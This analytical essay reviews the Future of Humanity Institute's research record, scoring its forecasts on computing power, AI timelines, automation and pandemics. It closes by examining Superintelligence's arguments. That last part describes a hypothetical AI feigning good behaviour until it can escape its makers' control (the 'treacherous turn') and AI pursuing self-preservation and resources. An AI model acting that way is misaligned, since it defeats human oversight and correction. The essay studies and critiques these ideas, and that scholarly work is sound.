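# The Future of Humanity Institute's research record: what it anticipated and what it missed

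## The institute and its own account of its research

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term prospects of humanity, especially the dangers that could end it and the technologies that could transform it. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics. They wrote about nuclear war, insurance models and the apparent absence of aliens, and in later years mainly about artificial intelligence (AI).

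James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) that a small part of the gift went to Bostrom's new institute, enough to pay a few people for three years. One of them was Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who arrived in January 2006 and stayed until the institute closed. Sandberg wrote its Final Report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the fullest statement of what its members thought they had achieved.

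The first large project, funded by the EU from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetic selection or other means to improve healthy minds and bodies. The institute then had three salaried researchers besides its director. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became his 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. Meanwhile, FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

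By Sandberg's figures, about 60 per cent of the institute's funding up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created, and about 20 per cent each came from the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors. (The Oxford Martin School's page *The Future of Humanity Institute* dates the end of the School's direct funding to 2012, but Sandberg counts another £1.2 million from the School between 2012 and 2014, through a programme on future technology.) Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Just before the pandemic FHI had around 40 staff. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. The AI governance team, by then the largest, left the university in 2021. In late 2023 the Faculty announced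 that it would not renew the remaining contracts.

### Four subjects

Existential risk was a core subject throughout the institute's existence, though the idea is older. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines it as any risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) divides existential catastrophes into four classes, based on "technological maturity", a state of near-maximal control over nature. Humanity might go extinct before reaching it, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in some irreparably bad form, or reach it in a good form and then lose everything. A stable world regime that blocked new technology forever would therefore count, even if it killed nobody. Bostrom conceded that most of the risk over the next century may lie in speculative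 scenarios to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability.

Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people at almost everything, from original scientific work to good judgment and dealing with others. The definition doesn't specify how a superintelligence might be built, and it excludes a program that surpasses every human at mathematics but is mediocre in other fields.

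AI governance became a named field at FHI in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe set up a programme there. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. He distinguished it from AI safety, which studies how to build the systems rather than the institutions around them, such as laws, treaties and the incentives of the firms building them.

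The institute had worked on macrostrategy from the start, though the label came later. Bostrom's definition, which Sandberg quotes, is the study of how what people do now may affect humanity's distant future. Much of this work consisted of looking for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that would radically change which course of action is best. For example, Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" argues that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over settling the universe quickly, if what matters is the total amount of good and the reachable universe could support an enormous number of worthwhile lives. On those premises, each year of delay loses a vast amount of value, but this is only a tiny fraction of what extinction would lose. The institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page accordingly treats existential risk as a key part of macrostrategy.

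### Three ways to be right early

Someone who studies the future can be right early by making a dated forecast that comes true. Bostrom's 1998 paper made a dated forecast when it argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. Scoring such a forecast requires its exact wording, its date and the outcome, as well as the forecaster's other forecasts, since anyone who makes enough of them will get some right. Forecasts about rare disasters are even harder to score. In an older entry on the blog where he later posted *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote of insurers that a successful career in predicting risk may be "nothing more than good luck in avoiding rare but disastrous events".

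Events can also bear out an argument that gives no date. At FHI, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled competing AI projects and found that a winner-takes-all contest might push competitors to hurry at the expense of safety. Evidence for this has to show that competition caused the neglect of safety. If AI companies neglected safety because they thought the dangers were imaginary, the result would match the model but wouldn't support it.

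A group may also pick a subject that later proves important, even if it is wrong about everything within that subject. Judging the choice requires knowing when the group began, who was already working on the subject, and how many of its other choices came to nothing. A subject's later popularity is weak evidence of its importance in FHI's case, because the institute set out to persuade funders, officials and engineers that its subjects mattered, which its members called field-building. The popularity may only reflect successful persuasion. The growth in what AI systems can do is much better evidence of the subject's importance than the number of institutes now studying them.

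### The claims in the Final Report

Oxford's research archive describes Future of Humanity Institute (2024) as an oral history and research summary. It runs to 92 pages, including many photographs and a poem. Sandberg warns at the start that the account "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and that the perspective is his own, although colleagues contributed. He never compares the institute's forecasts with their outcomes.

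Sandberg's central claim about AI is modest. He writes that few mainstream thinkers in the early days expected fast progress, and that FHI was "somewhat unusual" in thinking that AI could become transformative before very long and that even the most radical possibilities deserved study. In his view, the developments of the 2010s vindicated this exploration "to some extent", and those of the 2020s perhaps more. He is defending the decision to study the subject. He does not write that the institute foresaw the kind of machine learning that succeeded, and he notes that it surprised even people in the field. He also does not claim that events have confirmed the arguments about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, though he credits FHI with formalising discussions of them that were already under way in a small community. He goes further only for a 2019 report by the engineer Eric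 Drexler, which he thinks "prefigured many of the later developments".

For existential risk Sandberg claims that FHI "pioneered the systematic study and field-building", while granting that others had thought about extinction before. Some of the work he lists needs no verdict from the future, because a reader can check the reasoning now. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg himself considered what follows when scientists calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The calculation may contain a mistake, so the full probability is

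P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed),

where "sound" and "flawed" describe the calculation. Take invented numbers: the scientists arrive at one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that they have blundered, and if they have, the true probability is one in ten thousand. The second term is then one in ten million, about a hundred times the figure they published. Applied to the fear that particle accelerators might destroy the planet, the argument showed, in Sandberg's words, that earlier risk analysis was "somewhat flawed". That is a criticism of the analysis and no evidence that accelerators are dangerous.

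His claims about AI governance are mostly about how early FHI was and how the field grew. He writes that FHI was early to notice the danger of races between AI projects and the importance of international competition. He says Dafoe's programme and its research agenda gave the field "a name, a plan, and a home", and that world leaders now take seriously what people long regarded as eccentric. The difficulty about persuasion applies fully here, since the programme existed partly to attract that attention.

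The claims for macrostrategy are the least secure. Sandberg describes FHI as resting on two assumptions: that one can investigate humanity's long-term outcomes with some rigour, and that doing so yields insights useful for decisions. He writes that finding out how far these assumptions held was a major long-term focus, but he never reports the answer. In its closing statement, FHI went further and listed as a major contribution that it had shown rigorous research on such questions was possible.

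Sandberg also writes that many concepts "originally invented at FHI" have become almost commonplace. His examples include existential risk, astronomical waste and differential technological development (the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones). According to the dates in his footnotes, all three come from papers that Bostrom published in 2002 and 2003, before the institute existed. The list therefore includes ideas that members brought with them as well as ideas they developed there. Elsewhere Sandberg is more careful about credit, writing that for many topics FHI "was not the only early actor" and that associates outside it often did most of the field-building. An institute can be an important meeting place for a subject without being the first to work on it, so these qualifications matter for any claim that FHI was early.

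### Admitted faults

In three short paragraphs headed "Where we failed", Sandberg describes three organisational faults. The institute put too little effort into university politics and into social relations with its faculty. It misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, several times with serious results. It also failed to replace its informal early structure gracefully as it grew. Sandberg names no mistaken argument, failed forecast or badly chosen subject.

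Sandberg's admissions about the research are scattered through the historical and topical chapters, and he does not present them as failures. FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters between November 2005 and July 2007. He concedes that a fair amount of this may have been work done to satisfy grants, with little relevance to the institute's real questions. He describes the later collaboration with Amlin on insurance models as useful but "not a natural fit". Publication counts are therefore a poor guide to how much the institute did on the subjects it is now known for.

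Human enhancement was FHI's first major subject. The institute began to wind this work down around 2010, because its likely impact over the coming years looked minor next to that of catastrophic risk and AI. The academic debate had also settled into fixed positions. Anyone who credits FHI with picking AI early should also count enhancement against it, at least as a subject that did not become important as soon as expected. The institute does deserve credit for moving on without waiting for the field to collapse.

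Sandberg is frank about the limits of surveys of AI experts, a method FHI pioneered. He writes that their main finding is that there is little consensus, and that there is good reason to doubt both individual and combined answers as forecasts. Dafoe gave much the same warning in the 2018 research agenda, noting that the respondents had no known record of giving well-calibrated probabilities and no expertise in forecasting. Yet he put this warning in a footnote and used their answers on the opening page to show why the field was urgent. The surveys are decent evidence of what researchers believed, but Sandberg and Dafoe both use them as evidence for slightly more than that.

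Sandberg also briefly mentions that FHI's AI work focused mainly on risk from the systems themselves, "with no human maliciousness", though FHI organised a workshop that led to an influential 2018 report on malicious use. That description fits the technical work better than the governance work. Two of the four sources of catastrophe in Dafoe's agenda, entrenched totalitarianism and war between great powers, depend on what people do to one another with AI.

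The Final Report contains one change of mind about a result. In 2013 Armstrong and Sandberg argued that spreading between galaxies would be easier than earlier authors had assumed, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that a nearly empty universe is hard to rule out, even on optimistic guesses, because we know so little about each step from chemistry to civilisation. Sandberg calls the later analysis "more careful". It removes much of the puzzle, though it does not strictly contradict the 2013 paper.

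Sandberg was more critical in *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, the blog post he wrote on handing in his laptop. He suggests that FHI's intellectual failure, if it had one, was probably "developing a shared model of the world and future" that may have needed more constant challenge. He hopes for more organisations like FHI that do not think alike. He also says the institute did not consistently get to the bottom of its problems. Often, he writes, its members broke their tools on the rock, "just marked a likely mining spot" and moved on. He does not think anyone can yet judge the value of the whole enterprise.

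The remark about a shared model, though hedged, is the most serious of these because it affects how far the other testimony can be trusted. Sandberg's own research on insurance explains why. When many firms rely on the same few models, they make the same errors and are far more likely to fail together than firms that judge independently. Similarly, when several FHI researchers agree that their work is important, their agreement may be worth little more than one person's opinion. The institute's staffing could have made this worse, since people who truly love the work may also be the least inclined to doubt its premises. Sandberg roughly estimated that only about 30 per cent of those hired were offered an extension after their first contract, and he valued this system partly because it kept such people.

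As an insider, Sandberg is the best witness to what his colleagues were trying to do, when they took up a subject and why they dropped it. His admissions deserve extra weight because he is clearly fond of the institute. He is much less able to establish that nobody else was working on a problem, that a government acted because of an FHI paper, or that an argument was sound. He refuses to judge the institute's value, but some of its work can still be judged, since anyone can check a forecast whose date has passed.

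Ough's history supports the outline of the institute's account: the seed grant for three years, the early work on enhancement, the turn to AI and the freeze in late 2020. It is only partly independent, since he relied heavily on interviews with former staff and quotes the Final Report, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement. According to FHI lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but by the time Ough wrote *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Martin was dead and Bostrom could no longer recall which dinner had happened when. The institute had a running measure of its success, a number that Bostrom kept on a whiteboard and was believed to update at night. It rose slowly over the years and dropped after setbacks. Bostrom told Ough that how he calculated it was "shrouded in mystery".

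## Forecasts and estimates compared with what happened

### Computing power, brains and Go

In the Final Report, Sandberg singles out a forecast with specific dates that Bostrom made before the institute existed, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* The paper asked when computers would match the raw processing power of a human brain. For a high estimate, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. His low estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015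 and 2024.

Both forecasts came true. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, and Summit, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed 10¹⁷ in June 2018. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* assumed a slower doubling time of two years and still predicted the high figure before 2019, which also proved correct by a few months. These results don't show that either figure is enough for human-level AI. Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to run a brain-like network in real time, which is separate from the computation needed to train one. Companies now train their largest models on clusters far faster than 10¹⁷.

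The 1998 paper also contains a forecast about software, which Sandberg leaves out. Bostrom guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough for engineers to copy them. He called this "a wild guess", and it was wrong. Engineers succeeded without that understanding, by training very large neural networks with backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections according to its errors. Bostrom had thought this method suitable only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. He was right to prefer machines that learn over machines given facts by hand, but he favored the wrong learning method.

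Bostrom's main claim, that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the century, can still come true, with seven years left. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because he explained in 2008 that he had only meant to outline the case for it, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, that will be consistent with his estimate.

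Bostrom was too cautious about the game of Go. He wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in March 2016, less than two years after the book came out. Bostrom's estimate assumed a steady rate of improvement, but progress sped up sharply once DeepMind added deep neural networks to the older search methods. As with backpropagation, he judged fairly what existing techniques could do but underestimated what neural networks would do next.

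### What AI researchers expected

FHI also collected forecasts from AI researchers. The accuracy of these forecasts reflects on the field, and FHI can take credit only for collecting them. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists several earlier polls, although Sandberg writes that FHI pioneered systematic surveys of this kind. In one of the earlier polls, from the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The most common answer, given by a quarter of them, was more than fifty years, which proved correct.

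Bostrom and Müller, a philosopher then at FHI, ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied, or 31 per cent. The median dates were 2022 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for a 50 per cent chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance. These medians exclude respondents who answered "never", as 16.5 per cent did for the 90 per cent question.

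In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were leading experts, drawn from a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a branch of the field whose members already believed in pursuing that goal. The objection matters only moderately for the date of human-level AI, which the most cited authors put at 2050 and the conference group at 2040. It matters more for forecasts of what would follow. The conference group gave a median probability of 90 per cent that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level, compared with 50 per cent among the most cited authors. On average, the conference group also gave a 24 per cent chance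 that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe, compared with 8 per cent among the most cited authors.

The respondents also chose, from a list, the research approaches they thought likely to contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, ahead of neural networks (40), faster hardware (37) and large datasets (36). The last three together account for most of the progress since. None of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software, but 46 per cent of the conference group did. FHI had published a long roadmap on it in 2008.

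*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used a better sample. In May and June 2016 the surveyors wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied (21 per cent). FHI shares the credit for this survey. Two members of AI Impacts, a Californian research group, ran it with Dafoe and two others, according to the group's *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter this time, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 45 years. That figure is best quoted alongside two other results. When the surveyors asked some respondents about the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same thing as high-level machine intelligence,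 the answer was 122 years. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

Sandberg writes that later surveys "have typically found shorter and shorter timelines", and cites *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports an October 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15 per cent. Two other surveys took place between the earlier survey and this one, one in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), and one by Grace's group in 2022.

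| Asked in | Who answered | Year for a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 35 people at an FHI conference | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2019 | machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2022 | machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |

The definitions differ, so the jump from 2040 to 2061 need not mean that anyone changed their mind. The forecast barely moved from 2016 to 2022 and then fell by 13 years in the period when ChatGPT and GPT-4 launched, so the series shows one sudden drop rather than the steady decline implied by Sandberg's "shorter and shorter". People who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though the difference was not statistically significant. Not everyone has moved to early dates since the drop. In *Experts and Superforecasters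 Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert expected AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation in 2050, assuming that it happens this century.

### The 2016 milestones ten years later

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks and several occupations, and some of the forecast dates have now arrived. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year.

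Respondents to a 2016 survey expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" by 2026. Chatbots could do this at least two years earlier. The forecast depended on how the surveyors asked the question, and 2026 is an average of the answers to two versions. Respondents who were asked directly when AI would have an even chance of doing this gave a median of seven years, or 2023, which was closer to what happened.

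The forecast was that by 2024 machines would translate about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation, for most types of text and most popular languages. This is a less ambitious standard than the headline suggests. Current models meet it, but it is harder to say when they first did, because few people test machines against untrained bilinguals.

The survey's forecast for truck driving is 2027, so it can't be judged yet. The American company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but the forecast will be met only if machines can do the whole job better and more cheaply than people, including in bad weather and at loading docks.

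The researchers surveyed were badly wrong about mathematics. They thought it would take 43 years, until about 2059, for AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, including coming up with the theorems. They expected AI to take 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. In 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human had scored 90. AI has since solved open research problems, decades before the date the respondents gave. It is least clear whether AI has met the requirement to come up with the theorems, because people had usually posed the problems.

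The 2023 respondents did little better on this subject. Grace and colleagues report that the respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in 27 years. The Forecasting Research Institute found in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that both experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) had also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, one of them in mathematics.

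Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored all 32 tasks in early 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them and that the researchers had expected about 9. He then calculated a Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Had they expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as soon, they would have done worse.

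For comparison, suppose someone had expected 9 of the 32 tasks to be achieved but had no idea which, and so gave each a probability of 28 per cent. With 10 achieved, that person would have scored 0.22. On this evidence the researchers judged the overall pace well but had very little skill at telling which tasks would come first. Levermore judges them more favourably. When he shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, and he notes that his method of rounding probabilities down penalised them unfairly. He found that AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. He also warned that accuracy over a few years may be a poor guide to accuracy over several decades.

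### The figure of 47 per cent

The best-known number associated with FHI comes from *The Future of Employment*, first circulated in 2013, which estimated that 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation. The economist Carl Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne wrote it while working on the Oxford Martin programme on future technology. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on those labels and applied it to 702 occupations, using official data on how much each requires dexterity, creativity and social intelligence. The 47 per cent is the share of workers in occupations to which the model gave a probability of automation above 0.7.

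The figure is an estimate of what machines might be technically able to do over an unspecified period, which Frey and Osborne put at "perhaps a decade or two". It does not account for wages, regulation or new kinds of work. Sandberg rightly calls the claim widely cited and "misunderstood". Frey and Osborne did not predict mass unemployment, so the growth in American employment in the decade after 2013 does not refute their estimate.

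In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn raised a better objection to the method in a paper for the OECD. People with the same job title do different things, and most jobs in "automatable" occupations include tasks that are hard to automate. Counting tasks instead of occupations, they estimated that 9 per cent of jobs were automatable. Frey and Osborne later revisited their own argument in light of generative AI and accepted that machines had advanced into creative and social tasks they had treated as obstacles to automation, except where meeting in person matters. Their original figure may therefore have been too high for the reason Arntz and her colleagues gave, and they may also have rated some office and creative work as safer than it was. Nobody can score the figure exactly because it concerns feasibility and has no fixed date.

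### Catastrophes and the pandemic

FHI asked participants at its July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median estimates.

| Risk | At least a million dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 5% |
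| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 2% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | not asked | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the survey results with "a grain of salt". They omitted blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they do not state how many people took part. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes.

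One event that the survey participants considered has already happened. They put the chance of a natural pandemic killing a million people at 60 per cent, and COVID-19 has killed at least seven million by official counts. This assumes that the virus came from nature, and Sandberg writes that the status of the lab leak hypothesis "remains murky". If someone engineered it, the relevant figure is 30 per cent. Either way, the forecast did not require much foresight. The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed around a million people or more, so 60 per cent for the 92 years after the survey was, if anything, low.

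In 2008, the participants thought weapons built by molecular machines were as likely as superintelligent AI to end humanity, and more likely to kill a million people. Eighteen years later, AI has advanced enormously, while such weapons remain hypothetical. The estimates run to 2100, so this does not refute them, but they show that the people closest to FHI's subject had not singled out AI as the main danger.

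According to Sandberg, FHI's biosafety team noticed the new coronavirus in early 2020 and warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. He calls this good foresight, and it probably was, but he doesn't date or quote the warning. The World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January, so a difference of a few weeks determines whether the team was ahead. FHI still held a launch event for Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* on 6 March, about two weeks before lockdown, and few at the institute expected to be away from the office for as long as they were. FHI researchers also set up the Epidemic Forecasting Project to advise governments. Sandberg reports that it reached 10,000 users a day, but he doesn't report how accurate its forecasts were.

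That project led to FHI's best-known work on the pandemic. Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, collected the dates on which governments closed schools and businesses, banned gatherings or ordered people to stay at home between January and May 2020. They used a statistical model to link those dates to national counts of cases and deaths. The team came from many universities, but *FHI paper published in Science*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, describes the lead and senior authors as FHI employees and affiliates. Brauner and colleagues found that closing schools and universities together had a large effect, and that stay-at-home orders added only a small effect where the other measures were already in force. The study estimated past effects, so it can't be scored as a forecast. A follow-up by many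 of the same researchers found that such measures reduced transmission less in Europe's second wave than in the first, so the estimated effects cannot be applied unchanged to other periods.

Sandberg counts the paper among the ten "most widely referenced" that *Science* has ever published. This is wrong if he means academic citations. The index Scinapse counts 763 for Brauner and colleagues, which is a lot, but the 2004 *Science* paper that introduced graphene has tens of thousands. He may have meant the rankings by Altmetric, a company that measures online attention to research. In April 2024 it ranked Brauner and colleagues 12th among 83,338 items from *Science*, so the paper could plausibly have been in the top ten earlier. Altmetric classed 90 per cent of the people who had shared the paper on the social network X as members of the public and 6 per cent as scientists.

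### Estimates without an outcome

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six, the most quoted risk estimate to come out of FHI. Ord put the risk from AI that does not share human values at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. Nanotechnology, rated level with AI in 2008, was no longer listed separately. Ord stressed that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3 to 30 per cent for AI.

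No outcome in the near future can confirm or refute Ord's estimates. Even someone who believed the one in six figure would expect humanity to get through the century unharmed. Ord's total also allows for people taking the risks more seriously than they do now, so the warning might have helped make the century safe. In principle, one could check whether his smaller probabilities are about right for events that can happen more than once, but not for existential catastrophes.

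Ord's one in six is close to the 19 per cent of the 2008 survey, but the agreement is only weak support for his estimate. He had worked for years among the people who designed that survey and moved in the same circles as those who answered it. Such estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording, and were much lower when the question gave the odds of other rare events as examples. In the same 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Many of them had thought about the question far less than Ord, but they also had less at stake in the answer.

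Ord reassessed the estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), judging that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, with developments in both directions for pandemics and AI. To his credit, he treats the figures as beliefs that evidence can change, but revising them doesn't show whether the original figures were any good.

The forecasts that can be scored are too few and too selectively chosen to support a general verdict on FHI. The 1998 paper succeeded on hardware but failed on neuroscience, so a judgment of it depends on which part is quoted. Bostrom's three correct dates for computing power all depend on the same trend, so they are closer to one success than to three. Many of the examples are here because Sandberg remembered them or because they became famous, and people forget dull misses more easily than striking hits. A fair test would cover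 every dated claim that FHI's members published between 2005 and 2024, with the scoring rules fixed before anyone looked at the outcomes. It would still leave out much of the institute's work, which consists of arguments without dates.

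## Arguments about AI compared with the systems and policies that followed

### The steps in *Superintelligence*

FHI's best-known argument is that a machine far cleverer than people would probably be disastrous unless its makers took great care over its goals. Bostrom made this argument in his book *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book by the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2015), sets out its main steps. Some are points of logic, and others are predictions about things people can observe.

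The orthogonality thesis is the logical claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. In Brundage's example, an agent as clever as Einstein could want only to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill at achieving any goals, so the combination involves no contradiction. No experiment could refute the thesis, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will build such an agent. Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024) presents it as the claim that a superintelligence's goals may conflict with human values, but Bostrom needs further premises to reach that conclusion.

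Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis argues that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means: staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, perfecting technology and acquiring resources. This is hard to fault as reasoning about ideal agents, but it can fail as a forecast about real machines because engineers may build systems whose goals are too limited to make such means worthwhile.

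Fast self-improvement is an empirical claim. Bostrom describes the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as

dI/dt = O / R,

where O is the effort and skill that go into improving it ("optimization power") and R is the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). People supply the effort at first. Beyond a "crossover point" the system supplies most of it, so O grows with I. If R stays constant, growth becomes exponential, but if R rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. Bostrom didn't rule out a slow rise. He took a fast or moderate one seriously enough to argue that a single project might pull far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

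Brundage reports three early doubts about this step. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single project could improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thought that rising complexity might stop machines from becoming much more capable than people.

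In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", an AI behaves better as it becomes more capable, until it is strong enough not to need its makers' approval. He writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The AI may be pretending all along, but Bostrom also imagines one that sincerely tries to make its sponsor happy, and later discovers that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. In both cases, the AI behaves well while it is weak, as a safe one would, so its good behaviour can't show whether it is safe.

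The last step is that values are hard to specify. A superintelligence would do what its makers asked for, which may differ from what they wanted. Armstrong's example was a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" that seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. This step suggests that machines will tend to take plausible instructions disastrously literally, which should be observable in systems well below superintelligence.

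### What language models changed

Bostrom foresaw that people would have a long period of reassuring experience with AI before it became dangerous. In his scenario, the public gets used to driverless trucks and military drones, which have fewer accidents as they get smarter, and then researchers test a general AI in a closed environment. But he did not foresee that the first widely used general systems would learn mainly from human writing. They could discuss ethics sensibly years before they could do original science, and companies released them to the public one version at a time while they still made elementary mistakes.

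Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in FHI's governance group, had criticised the argument before most of this happened. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) is a long interview with him for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, recorded about a year before it was published. Garfinkel mainly objected that the argument assumes a "brain in a box", a single system that leaps ahead of a world otherwise much like the present. If abilities grow gradually, he said, weaker systems will fail in smaller ways first, and people will notice. He also pointed out that engineers already trained machines to do things nobody could specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so machines might be able to learn human preferences too.

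Garfinkel objected to the method of reasoning behind instrumental convergence. Most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open, yet nobody expects to fly in such a plane, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, even if most possible goals would make an AI dangerous, the process of building it might favour the harmless ones. The point is sound, but it leaves open whether training does favour harmless goals. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that he no longer found the book's central argument very compelling but still considered AI safety a high priority. He thought some newer arguments were more plausible, but said that many of them amounted to a couple of recent blog posts.

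In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett draws a stronger conclusion from GPT-4. He criticizes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI since before FHI existed. Barnett separates three tasks: getting an AI to understand human values, getting it to give a usable judgment of which outcomes are good, and making it care about that judgment. He accepts that MIRI never thought the first task was the hard part, but argues that it did expect trouble with the second. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. GPT-4 would not make that mistake, and anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an ordinary person's. Barnett concludes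 that the second task is easier than MIRI suggested, and says explicitly that the third remains.

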